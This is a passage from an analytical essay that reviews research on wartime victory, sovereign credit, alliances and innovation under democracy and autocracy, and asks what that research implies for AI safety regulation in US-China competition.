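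One of the draws that Downes restored was the Vietnam War. By his account, President Lyndon Johnson decided in December 1964 to bomb North Vietnam and then waited for a provocation to justify it. Officials had told him that escalation would probably bring a long and costly stalemate. He went ahead partly because he thought withdrawal would cause a political backlash and destroy his domestic program, the Great Society. The prospect of answering to voters thus contributed to his decision to escalate, although it is supposed to keep leaders out of bad wars.

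Reiter points out that Johnson heard a range of advice on Vietnam, from George Ball and Hubert Humphrey, who argued for withdrawal, to members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted heavier attacks. Johnson correctly judged that victory was unlikely and that limited escalation would not bring in China or the Soviet Union. Reiter contrasts this with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which five members of the Politburo approved in secret after the head of the KGB understated the force required. He adds that one exception cannot refute a theory about probabilities.

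His reply is a better defense of the claim that democratic leaders are well informed than of the claim that they are cautious, because Johnson knew the odds and fought anyway. Other evidence on caution is mixed. Downes cites work by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that neither victory nor defeat systematically affected whether democratic leaders lost office. Reiter cites a later study in which Goemans found that defeat makes elected leaders more likely to lose power by irregular means, such as a coup. That would give them a reason for caution, but not one that comes from elections. Desch notes that defeated autocrats often face exile, prison or death, which should make them careful too.

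Researchers disagree even about what counts as victory. For example, Desch counts Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon as a draw, while Reiter and Stam count it as a win. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) defends judging a war by whether an army achieved its operational goals. He argues that judging by long-term benefit would mean reclassifying many autocratic victories too, including Germany's conquests early in World War II.

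### Coalitions, wealth and power

Many studies divide each war into pairs of opponents. If three allies fight two enemies, the data contain six contests, although the war had only one outcome. *Reassessing the democratic advantage in interstate wars using k-adic datasets* avoids this by treating each war as a single event with several participants. This reanalysis changes several earlier results, and the link between democracy and victory appears strongest for states that join a war already under way.

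A state that joins a war late can watch the fighting before deciding whether to take part and on which side, so late entry offers the clearest opportunity for a selection effect. Neither leading country has that opportunity in AI, since both have been competing for years. However, Downes found no significant advantage for joiners, so this result also depends on how a researcher arranges the data.

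Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, compare democracy with two rival explanations for victory in war, wealth and military capabilities. All three make victory more likely, but capabilities have the largest effect, followed by wealth and then democracy. The democratic advantage also isn't universal among democracies, because it depends on whether Henderson and Bayer class Israel as Western or non-Western. Democracy could still be important. If democratic institutions help a country grow rich, a model that holds wealth constant will miss that part of their effect. Similarly, American advantages in money and chips would not by themselves show that democracy helps in AI.

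### Long wars and insurgencies

Competition in AI has already outlasted many wars, and democracies appear to do worse the longer a war lasts. In wars between 1816 and 1990, democracies were more likely to win at first, but after about 18 months autocracies were. By then democracies were much more likely to quit, or to settle for a draw or a loss. Downes's objection about draws is therefore more serious, because excluding draws removes an outcome that democracies are especially likely to accept.

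*Democratic victory and war duration* (Nakao, 2026) uses game theory to compare two explanations for this pattern other than the selection effect. In one model, leaders face audience costs, the political damage they suffer at home if they back down from a public threat or promise. These costs keep a democratic leader who has promised to fight from surrendering quickly, so wars that a democracy is losing drag on and the long wars include more of its defeats. In the other, democratic soldiers fight less effectively as time passes. Both models predict that democracies do better with fast-moving campaigns than with attrition, so the existing evidence, which fits that prediction, can't show which explanation is right. Henderson and Bayer find no significant relationship between democracy and the length of wars once they account for wealth and capabilities.

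Neither of Nakao's explanations applies easily to AI. Reiter and Stam attribute much of democracies' impatience to casualties, which steadily erode public support for a war. AI development has no comparable casualties. Voters could turn against it for other reasons, such as lost jobs, but how quickly the public tired of past wars is no basis for predicting when.

Wars against insurgents are a closer test of the handicap claim, because democracies are often said to lose them by being unwilling to take casualties or use enough brutality. Gil Merom's book *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* studies France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. All three were democracies, so these cases cannot show whether an autocracy would have done better. Jason Lyall's *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010) compared democracies with autocracies and found no reliable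 difference in whether they won or how long they fought. This is evidence against the idea that democratic scruples are a general handicap in such wars, and also against the idea that democracies are generally better at fighting.

### What carries over to AI

Reiter and Stam apply their findings to competition between the United States and China, arguing in Good Authority that democracy will be an advantage in this century's geopolitical contests. Whether the war record supports the same conclusion about AI competition depends on why democracies win wars.

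If democracies win mainly by choosing their wars, the 63 percent success rate of democracies under attack is a better guide to AI competition than the 93 percent rate of democracies that start wars. It is still an imperfect guide, because attackers tend to pick states they expect to beat. Governments also have some choice about which AI contests to enter. A government could decline a race to superintelligence, for example, and still compete to put existing systems to use. But a country gains from declining a contest only if it can tolerate the result when its rival wins.

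If democracies win wars because accountability improves their decisions, more of the finding applies to AI competition, and it favors some constraints over others. Reiter and Stam say that democracies make their worst mistakes when leaders suppress debate or work in secret, as before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and the Iraq War of 2003. A law requiring AI developers to test their models and publish the results would reveal problems while there is still time to act on them. A moratorium would not do this, so the argument doesn't support one.

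The effect of accountability also depends on what voters punish. President Johnson expected more blame for leaving Vietnam than for a stalemate. Similarly, a president who expects more blame for falling behind China than for an AI accident will feel pressure to loosen safety constraints. The executives who decide when to release a frontier model are not accountable to voters.

Under either explanation, the studies do not measure how safety rules affect a state's chance of winning, because their data do not cover the rules each state's armed forces followed. Suppose accountability raised a democracy's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and legal limits lowered it by 5. The data would show a 25-point advantage, even though the democracy would have done better without the limits. A democratic advantage is therefore compatible with the claim that safety rules are a handicap, and Downes's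 finding of no significant advantage is compatible with the rules doing no harm.

A closer test is to follow the same country as it sheds constraints. Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, did this for 135 armed conflicts since 1948. Ten years after a conflict began, the countries involved scored 13 percent lower on an index of democracy than comparable countries at peace. Governments had censored the press, purged judges and restricted civil liberties. Countries that became more autocratic during a conflict were no more likely to win it, and unstable institutions made victory less likely.

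This is evidence against the belief that a democracy must become more like its enemy to defeat it. The evidence is limited because 78 percent of the conflicts were civil wars, only about a third ended in a clear victory, and governments in trouble may be the most tempted to seize new powers. The constraints these governments shed were also political, and skipping a safety test might make a weapon work sooner in a way that censoring a newspaper doesn't.

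## Studies of credit, threats and alliances

Some political scientists go further than Benmelech and Monteiro and argue that limits on a government can add to its power. In *The Democratic Advantage*, Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue that a government that can't easily break its promises borrows more cheaply and so can sustain a rivalry for longer. Others have argued that democracies make more believable threats and more dependable allies for much the same reason. If a safety rule worked this way, the handicap claim would leave out the rule's benefits.

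### Why lenders preferred a limited king

Nobody can send bailiffs to a king, so anyone who lends to one has to judge whether he will choose to repay. Suppose a lender could safely earn a return r elsewhere and sees a chance p that the government will repay nothing. The interest rate i that makes the loan worthwhile satisfies

(1 − p)(1 + i) = 1 + r.

If r is 3 percent, a 10 percent chance of default means an interest rate of 14.4 percent, and a 1 percent chance means a rate of 4 percent.

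Schultz and Weingast argue that liberal institutions, such as parliaments, let the people who own government debt punish a leader who defaults, so leaders default less often and lenders charge less interest. Good credit also lets a government borrow in an emergency instead of suddenly raising taxes and damaging the economy that pays for its army, and these savings add up over a long rivalry.

Their main case is Britain's rivalry with France from 1688 to 1815. Earlier English kings had given lenders reason to worry. In 1617 James I forced lenders in London to lend him about £100,000 for one year at 10 percent. According to *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989), he paid the interest at the end of the year but refused to repay the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for it. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

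The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William III, who had to share power with Parliament. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, and Parliament began to set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. The Bank of England, which opened in 1694, added a private check because it handled both the government's old loans and its new ones. A king who stopped paying interest on old loans would have had trouble drawing on his current loan.

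North and Weingast give these figures for what followed:

| | 1688 | 1697 | 1730–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government debt | about £1 million | £16.7 million | £51.4 million |
| Annual spending | £1.8 million | £7.9 million | £5.6 million |
| Interest rate | 6 to 30 percent, on small short-term loans | 6.3 percent, long-term | 3 percent, long-term |

The first long-term loans, in 1693 and early 1694, had carried 14 percent interest. Borrowing many times more money usually means paying a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer from the falling rates that lenders thought the government had become a much safer borrower. They argue that the borrowed money played a critical role in defeating France.

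According to Velde and Weir's *The Financial Market and Government Debt Policy in France, 1746–1793*, the French monarchy was a persistent default risk and paid high rates even on its safest debt. *On French Interest Rates*, a blog post by @HDI1780 (2014) that reproduces their yearly estimates, puts the yield on a relatively safe French bond at 6.54 percent in 1746, when France was at war, and 4.79 percent in 1751, when it was at peace. Britain had borrowed at 3 percent in 1739. With £1 million a year to spend on interest, a state can carry £33 million of debt at 3 percent but only £21 million at 4.79 percent. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but a gap of that size would matter in a century of repeated wars.

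Their other case is the Cold War, when the United States could pay for rearmament by selling bonds to willing buyers. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins reports that federal revenue, after inflation, was lower in 1982–84 than in 1981, yet spending rose by more than 8 percent. The Heritage Foundation's *Defending the Reagan Deficits*, a partisan defense of that borrowing, says that Reagan spent $800 billion more on the military than previously planned and that this ended the Cold War. The Soviet Union had no comparable bond market, and in 1957 it froze repayments on bonds it had pressed its citizens to buy.

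This case is weaker than the British one. The American economy was much larger than the Soviet one throughout, and a planned economy can assign steel and engineers to the army without borrowing. The two countries did differ in their access to credit, but it is hard to tell how much this contributed to the outcome.

### Does Parliament deserve the credit?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006) find in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688. These rates rose and fell with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

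Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates don't show the first effects of the reforms, because lenders who distrust a borrower mostly refuse to lend, and a refused loan leaves no interest rate in the records. Before 1688 nobody voluntarily made long-term loans to the English Crown. After the reforms, lenders made such loans at 13.5 percent in 1694 and at 8.5 percent by 1699. Cox concedes that Britain took another generation to match its strongest competitors.

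The two accounts are compatible if the reforms quickly allowed the government to borrow but only slowly lowered the interest rate it paid. The delay matters a great deal for AI. If a country constrains its developers now but doesn't earn full trust until the 2060s, that will be too late, but a benefit that starts within five years, as Cox's figures suggest, could still be useful.

Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about which limit constrained the king. They stress the threat to depose him, but Cox thinks that threat was too dangerous to use. In his account, Parliament's power came mainly from a milder sanction, the ability to force out ministers who had advised a bad decision. A penalty that people expect to be applied can be more effective than a harsher one they don't expect, so an AI law that can only be enforced by shutting a company down may be less effective than one with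 smaller penalties that companies expect regulators to use.

Britain's cheap credit may have other explanations. Poast (2015), in *Central banks at war*, gives central banks the key role in wartime borrowing, and autocrats can charter them too. Britain's low rates may also partly reflect its strength. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes a model in which lenders charge less to the country they expect to win, because it is less likely to default. The cheap money then pays for more weapons, which makes victory even more likely. Shea (2014), in *Financing Victory*, instead treats cheap credit as the cause, arguing that it lets a state fight without overburdening its citizens, which brings political benefits that matter more to democratic leaders than to autocrats.

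### Borrowers today

Studies of recent decades find a smaller and less consistent advantage for democracies. Kalyanpur reviews this literature in *Does Democracy Pay?*. Sebastian Saiegh found that democracies in the developing world were more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts, and that the two paid similar interest rates. Schultz and Weingast's mechanism depends on domestic lenders who can punish the government, but many lenders to poorer countries are foreigners, who cannot vote there.

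Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012) traced part of this result to a selection effect. In the 1980s and 1990s most autocracies never entered the bond market, so studies that compared interest rates or credit ratings left out the governments that lenders trusted least. Democracies were about four times as likely as autocracies to have a credit rating. Once they corrected for the selection effect, and for the possibility that democracy itself affects national income, Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh found that democracies had easier access to the bond market and better ratings.

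Democracies' advantage in borrowing also depends on conditions in credit markets. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues examined about 245,000 bond issues by 131 countries between 1990 and 2016. Democratic institutions helped governments to borrow when credit was scarce and investors were nervous, but made little difference when credit was plentiful. Ahuja, Mosley and Rosendorff (2026) suggest that Chinese lending also helps explain the weak results, because it has made it easier for autocracies in the developing world to issue bonds. An autocratic rival can therefore reduce the disadvantage that other autocracies face from lacking constraints.

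Some parts of democracy seem to worry lenders. Dasgupta and Ziblatt studied 26 countries between 1800 and 1920 and found that borrowing costs rose sharply after governments extended the vote, and stayed high for decades. New voters were poorer than existing voters and had less to lose from a default. Political scientists' measures of democracy include both limits on rulers and mass participation, but only the limits reassured lenders.

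Disclosure may affect creditworthiness more than regime type does. Cormier studied 63 developing countries from 2005 to 2016 and found that governments that reported their debts openly were more creditworthy. Regime type lost most of its significance once he accounted for disclosure. Democracies do not always disclose more, however. Bau and colleagues found that governments publish less about their debts around scheduled elections, when bad news would hurt them most.

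### Who would pay for a limit on AI?

Limits on England's king directly benefited his lenders, so they offered him cheaper loans. A safety rule strengthens a country in the same way only if someone who values the rule can give the country something in return.

A hospital or a foreign ministry may prefer a model whose developer must by law test it and report the results. It is less certain that investors would. Wellhausen, in research that Kalyanpur describes, looked at 237 cases in which foreign companies took governments to arbitration over their investments. When seizing property improved a government's finances, its bondholders did not mind. They cared about the promises made to them, and about other people's property rights only when the budget suffered. By the same reasoning, investors in an AI company would welcome a rule that protected them from lawsuits or sudden bans, but might give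 no credit for one that mainly protected the public.

The limits on the English king also took away little that the state needed. They stopped him from defaulting but left him able to borrow and spend far more than before. Rules on testing and disclosure are similar, since they let developers keep building. A moratorium stops development itself, and nothing in the history of public debt suggests that its benefits would make up for that loss.

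The National Interest's *Why Democracies Dominate* applies the credit argument to the rivalry with China and counts better access to financial markets as an American strength. That strength is limited because American companies, not the Treasury, raise most of the money for AI data centers, and because the government's own credit is under strain. In 2024 the government spent 3.1 percent of GDP on interest and 3.0 percent on defense, according to *Ferguson's Law*, a Hoover Institution paper that treats spending more on interest than on defense as dangerous for a great power.

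### Are democratic threats more believable?

Leaders can bind themselves by speaking in public. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis between two states in which each leader can, at any moment, attack, back down or let the crisis continue. The audience costs of backing down grow as the crisis continues. The side whose costs rise faster is less likely to retreat, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to give way. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders face steeper audience costs, which would make their threats more informative.

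In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish empty threats. He asked American adults to read about a country that invaded its neighbor. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

Later experiments made that penalty look smaller and easier to avoid. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) found that some people disapproved of the threat itself, whether or not the president carried it out, so the earlier design overstated how much voters care about consistency. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) found that voters were much more forgiving when a president said new information had changed his mind. A president who wanted to drop an AI safety commitment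 could readily cite new intelligence about Chinese progress, which is always plausible and usually secret.

Experiments can show how voters react to a story, but not whether foreign governments take democratic threats more seriously. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser examined that question in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). Earlier researchers had found that states were less likely to respond with force when a democracy started a dispute, and took this as evidence that democratic threats worked. Downes and Sechser pointed out that the earlier datasets contain few explicit threats, and that a state that doesn't fight back has not necessarily given in. They instead studied 210 demands backed by threats of force between 1918 and 2001, and found that democracies were no more likely than other states to get what they demanded.

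Autocrats may also be punished for backing down. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argues that this depends on whether some group at home can see a leader retreat and has the power to remove him. Senior members of a ruling party or a military junta often can do both. She found that most kinds of autocracy signaled their resolve about as well as democracies did, and that the exceptions were mainly regimes built around one man. She judged this by whether the other side responded with force, so Downes and Sechser's criticism applies to her measure as well. Still, both studies are evidence against the idea that democracies are especially good at making credible threats.

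Evidence from credit markets is consistent with Weeks's argument. According to Kalyanpur, DiGiuseppe and Shea found that a one-step fall in a country's credit rating raised a leader's risk of losing office by about 30 percent in democracies and 155 percent elsewhere. Autocrats depend on a small group of supporters whom they have to keep paying. China's leaders could therefore have strong domestic reasons to keep some of their promises. However, Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands since Weeks wrote, which by her reasoning makes China's promises harder to believe.

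### Do democracies keep faith with allies?

Brett Ashley Leeds and her colleagues read alliance treaties and found that states kept their promises in about three quarters of the wars that triggered them. Researchers had earlier thought that allies were unreliable, because only about a quarter of them joined a partner's war. But many treaties didn't cover all of those wars, since they promised only limited help, such as help against one named enemy.

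Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) examines which states broke their alliance commitments in wars from 1816 to 1944. Democracies were less likely than other states to break them, and major powers were more likely. States were also more likely to break a commitment if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it.

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found instead, in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene when an ally was at war. They argued that elections bring new coalitions to power, and that the people who gain from having an alliance on paper may not be willing to fight for it.

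Leeds measures whether a state did what its treaty required, while Gartzke and Gleditsch measure whether it came to its partner's aid. A democracy that promised little and kept its promise would look reliable in her data and unreliable in theirs. This explanation is plausible because Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, found that democracies do tend to make more limited promises. Part of their good record is therefore another selection effect, since they choose promises that are easy to keep.

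However reliable they are as allies, democracies fight in larger coalitions. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015) studied wars and lesser military disputes from 1816 to 2000 in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*. Larger coalitions won more often, and coalition size accounted for most of the link between democracy and victory, or all of it in some versions of the analysis.

One of the models in Graham and colleagues' *Appendix* uses 353 observations of states at war to estimate jointly how democracy relates to having partners and how having partners relates to victory. Its estimates imply that a state with an even chance of winning alone would have about a 72 percent chance with two partners. Being a democracy without partners would raise its chance only to about 54 percent, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Out of 24 such models, they report one in which democracy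 had a statistically stronger effect on victory than the coalition did, and that model measured the partners' combined capabilities instead of their number.

States seem to prefer allies like themselves, and autocracies do this almost as much as democracies. In a typical year, 9.4 percent of pairs of democracies were allied, compared with 7.7 percent of pairs of autocracies and 3.0 percent of mixed pairs. In the Korean War, though, 16 of the 22 countries on the United Nations side were democracies, many of them far from Asia and with little direct stake. Graham and colleagues suggest that democracies' war aims are easier to share, because when the aim is to repel an invasion, another country joining does not reduce each victor's share of the spoils.

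Causation is a problem here as well. States like to join the side that is winning, so a large coalition may be partly a result of good prospects. If coalitions do explain democratic victories, the finding suggests that in AI competition the United States should worry less about how its political system compares with China's and more about whether its partners stay with it.

### The coalition over chip-making machines

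A coalition of this kind already exists in AI. A few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the machines that produce advanced chips. ASML, which is Dutch, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the license that ASML needed to ship one to China.

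In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers much more broadly. The companies complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take the sales they had lost. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced of ASML's immersion machines, an older technology that can still make fairly advanced chips. Neither country's rules named China, although both governments knew the rules would restrict China's supply of compute.

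The allies cooperated only partly because of shared values. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the United States claims legal authority over some foreign products made with American technology, so it could threaten to impose its own rules if the allies did not act. When it extended that authority in December 2024, it exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, rewarding them for having their own controls.

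The arrangement came under strain in 2025. The Trump administration put tariffs on goods from both allies. In October the House Select Committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading toolmakers in 2024. Differences between the three countries' rules had let Dutch and Japanese companies make sales that American companies could not.

The same autumn, the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, which would have covered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia the next day. China blocked exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The United States then suspended its new rule for a year as part of a truce with China, but the Dutch were still in a dispute that American policy had helped to start.

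In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to Chinese customers. The United States has a harder time asking ASML and Tokyo Electron to give up Chinese sales when an American company is resuming them. The next month Trump threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands, with tariffs over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. Some American analysts would rather offer allies more. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* that the United States should export advanced compute to other countries and withhold it only from China.

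The coalition survived changes of government in all three countries, and the Netherlands extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. That fits Leeds's view of democratic partners better than Gartzke and Gleditsch's, but a single case in which the United States had so much leverage can't settle their dispute.

The coalition is only indirectly relevant to the handicap claim, because it adds to the lead that gives a country room for precautions in the basic race model. A quarrel with the Dutch government could therefore leave the United States less room for safety than a testing requirement would. No study has tested whether American safety rules make allies more willing to cooperate, but governments that regulate AI themselves might find it easier to persuade voters to accept lost sales if Washington was accepting costs too.

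### Law, pledges and the next election

A rival that might slow down if the United States did must decide whether to believe an American promise to do so. English lenders had three reasons to believe the king's promise to repay them: people like them sat in Parliament, the king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and a default would have interrupted his income. A company's voluntary pledge gives little such assurance, because the managers who wrote it can usually rewrite it, as Google did with its promise not to build AI weapons. Changing a statute requires a vote, and courts can enforce it in the meantime.

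China's government, however, is in the position of Saiegh's foreign lenders, because it has no seats in Congress and cannot punish an American president who breaks his word. An American law would reassure it only if enough Americans wanted the law for their own reasons and would fight its repeal. A safety law that protects Americans from hacking or dangerous products has such defenders, but few would fight for one passed mainly as a gesture to Beijing.

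Political division makes any such promise weaker. *Political Institutions, Credible Commitment, and Sovereign Debt in Advanced Economies* (Breen and McMenamin, 2011) reports that lenders to rich countries see a more credible commitment where parties share power and hold similar positions. The two main parties in the United States hold very different positions, and presidents can undo many rules without Congress. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before companies had to comply.

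Treaties appear to be more durable than rules of that kind. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that when a new leader came to power with a different base of supporters, autocracies became more likely to abandon an alliance early but democracies did not. However, an alliance usually has support in both parties, and it is doubtful that AI safety rules do.

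Even a law that the next Congress can repeal may reassure a rival in AI, which needs less assurance than a bondholder. Someone who lends for thirty years has handed over the money and must trust every government in between. A state that slows its AI program can speed up again whenever it likes, so it only needs to learn soon enough that the other side has stopped complying. Suppose Congress takes four months to repeal a safety law in public, and China needs two months to return to full speed. China would lose nothing by having waited. If an American company secretly abandoned a pledge and China found out six months later, the company would have gained at least six months. Fudenberg and Koh identify this danger of secrecy.

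The clearest advantage of a public law over a pledge is therefore that it gives warning, but it does so only if it also makes compliance visible, through outside inspectors or published reports, since a company can break a law in secret too. The studies of debt apply fairly well here. Disclosure predicted creditworthiness better than regime type did, and governments were most tempted to withhold information just before elections. But Copelovitch and colleagues found, and Kalyanpur also reports, that openness about the financial system lowered borrowing costs only for governments whose debts were already low. When debts were high, the figures confirmed lenders' fears. Published reports on American AI would likewise reassure Beijing only if they contained evidence of restraint.

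Lawmakers also have to decide how hard the law should be to repeal. The harder it is, the more a rival can rely on the law, but the longer the country stays bound if the rival ignores it. A law could instead require a few months' public notice before its limits end, and let them lapse if inspectors find that the other side is racing ahead. This would make the law somewhat less credible but give the country a way out, which would answer the complaint that a self-imposed constraint binds a democracy whatever its rival does.

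## Studies of innovation under democracy and under regulation

A country could lose the lead in AI if a safety law slows invention, even if the law makes the country more trustworthy. This worry combines the claims that autocracies innovate faster than democracies and that regulation reduces innovation. Each claim needs its own evidence, because regime type is a poor guide to how heavily a state regulates business. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) point out in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* that Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain score low on democracy but high on pro-market institutions.

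### Democracy, growth and patents

The 20 percent gain in GDP per person that von Knebel cites matches the estimate in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019). The paper covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, and its measure of democracy records 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because countries tend to democratize just after their economies have shrunk. The paper uses three methods to address this. The first controls for each country's recent GDP, the second compares countries that democratized with similar ones that didn't, and the third uses waves of democratization in neighboring countries to predict which countries would change. With all three methods, GDP per person was estimated to be 20 to 25 percent higher after 25 years. A 20 percent gain over that period equals about 0.7 percentage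 points of extra growth a year.

The measure combines free elections, limits on the executive and broad participation, so the result can't show which of them matters, let alone what a rule on testing AI would do. Acemoglu and colleagues call their evidence on the sources of the extra growth less clear-cut, but it seems to come from investment, schooling, health care and economic reform, none of which requires a country to invent anything.

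Patents are a more direct measure of invention, and by that measure democracy's advantage mostly disappears. Democracies produce more patents than autocracies, but *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017), which followed 156 countries between 1964 and 2010, found that becoming a democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or how original they were. The raw gap may therefore reflect wealth, education or other things that democracies tend to have. Other researchers cite *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues), which used patent and trademark applications from 132 countries, as evidence that democracy does promote innovation.

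Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim tried to reconcile these results by looking for indirect effects. Using data on 121 countries from 2000 to 2010, they estimated how much democracy improves press freedom and pro-market institutions, and how much each of those increases patents. Press freedom accounted for nearly all of the indirect benefit. An autocracy that moved up 12 points on the 20-point democracy scale would gain about 6 percent more patents through greater press freedom.

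That gain offsets only about 16 percent of the estimated negative effect that democracy had on patents apart from the two indirect channels. Taken at face value, the same 12-point move would leave a country with roughly 29 percent fewer patents overall, although the margin of error includes no change. I would not read much into the negative figure, because the method relies on changes within each country, and few countries changed their institutions much in those eleven years.

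Other evidence also links free information to invention. *Academic Freedom and Innovation*, which covers 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, associates a one-standard-deviation rise in academic freedom with 41 percent more patents two years later, according to R&D Today. If open information explains the increase, a law that requires AI developers to publish their test results preserves the benefit, but one that required them to keep research secret would reduce it.

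### Police data and Chinese facial recognition

The best evidence for an autocratic advantage in AI comes from China's facial-recognition industry. Companies that build this software need huge numbers of face images taken from different angles, which Chinese police forces have. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether companies that work for the police also develop more products for ordinary customers. Police contracts could have the opposite effect by taking up engineers' time.

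They identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and matched them to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and to the official register of new software. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They compared how much each group's output grew after its first contract. After three years, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more. From this difference, they estimate that the extra data contributed 1.9 products, or 20.2 percent of the earlier level. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9 percent.

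Because the study compares two groups of police contractors, its estimate excludes much of the benefit of simply having a government customer. The groups had similar trends before their contracts, and the result held when Beijing and Shanghai were excluded and for firms working outside their home provinces, which makes political connections an unlikely explanation. The measure of output is cruder, because a language model sorted the software by intended customer with a median accuracy of 72 percent, and a count of products shows little about their quality. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang speculated that firms gain because they can use the same algorithm for police and commercial products.

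Beraja, Kao and colleagues connected this to repression in *AI-tocracy* (2023). Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, and areas that had bought more of it had less unrest when the weather favored protest. Firms that won contracts in areas with recent unrest produced 48.6 percent more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not appear to suffer. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the new products were mostly small improvements on existing technology.

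Together, the two studies are good evidence that an autocracy's demand for surveillance helps its surveillance industry. They don't show how large the advantage over democracies is, because both compare Chinese firms with other Chinese firms. Democratic governments can also spur the development of technology by buying it, and the internet grew out of American military research.

### Do general-purpose models benefit too?

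The facial-recognition result depends on the state holding data that companies can't get elsewhere and that is useful for commercial products. Street footage meets both conditions for facial recognition but is of little use for a chatbot, which is trained mainly on data from the internet.

Other kinds of government data could matter more. Beraja and colleagues mention health records and satellite data, and Angela Huyue Zhang writes in Project Syndicate that companies in the United Arab Emirates have trained models on anonymized hospital data. She also points to Falcon, an Emirati language model that rivaled some American ones in 2023. A state-funded institute built it, so it is better evidence for the value of public money than of surveillance. Democracies also hold health and satellite data and can share them under privacy rules.

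In *How Democratic Culture Is Affecting the US-China Race to Develop AI*, the legal scholar Cecil Abungu rejects the idea that American democracy is a serious disadvantage in AI. He argues that some AI tools need less data than others, that data from one place may not work well in another, and that limited access to data has pushed American researchers toward synthetic, or computer-generated, data. The first two points limit China's data advantage but don't remove it. Assessing the third would require comparing what these researchers have achieved with what they would have achieved with more data.

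Even where the advantage is real, it comes from weak privacy protection, so an American government could not match it by dropping safety tests.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Patents and software releases measure invention, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most of a technology's economic benefit by using it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, raise productivity only as many industries adopt them, which can take decades. Ding therefore expects the greatest gains to go to the country with enough trained engineers, and strong enough links between universities and industry, to spread the technology widely.

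In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in important parts of the electronics industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States gained more from computers than Japan did, because more of its economy used them.

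If AI follows this pattern, a short delay in releasing the best model matters less than whether hospitals, factories and offices use AI well. The rules to worry about would then be those that fall on users, which is Scott Alexander's complaint about Colorado's law. Autocracies might have an edge in adoption. Zhang cites a 2022 Ipsos survey in which respondents in China and Saudi Arabia were the most optimistic about AI.

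Ding's theory concerns long-run economic power, and it applies less well to a system that could give its owner a sudden military advantage. It would also be a poor guide if AI came to do most AI research, because the leader could then use its best model to build the next one before the rest of the economy had adopted either. People who expect AI to take over that research will care more about who is first.

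### A French threshold

Studies of regulation test the handicap claim more directly than comparisons of regime type do, because they can compare firms in the same country with and without a rule. In France, for example, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and meet several other obligations. An unusually large number of French firms stay just below that size.

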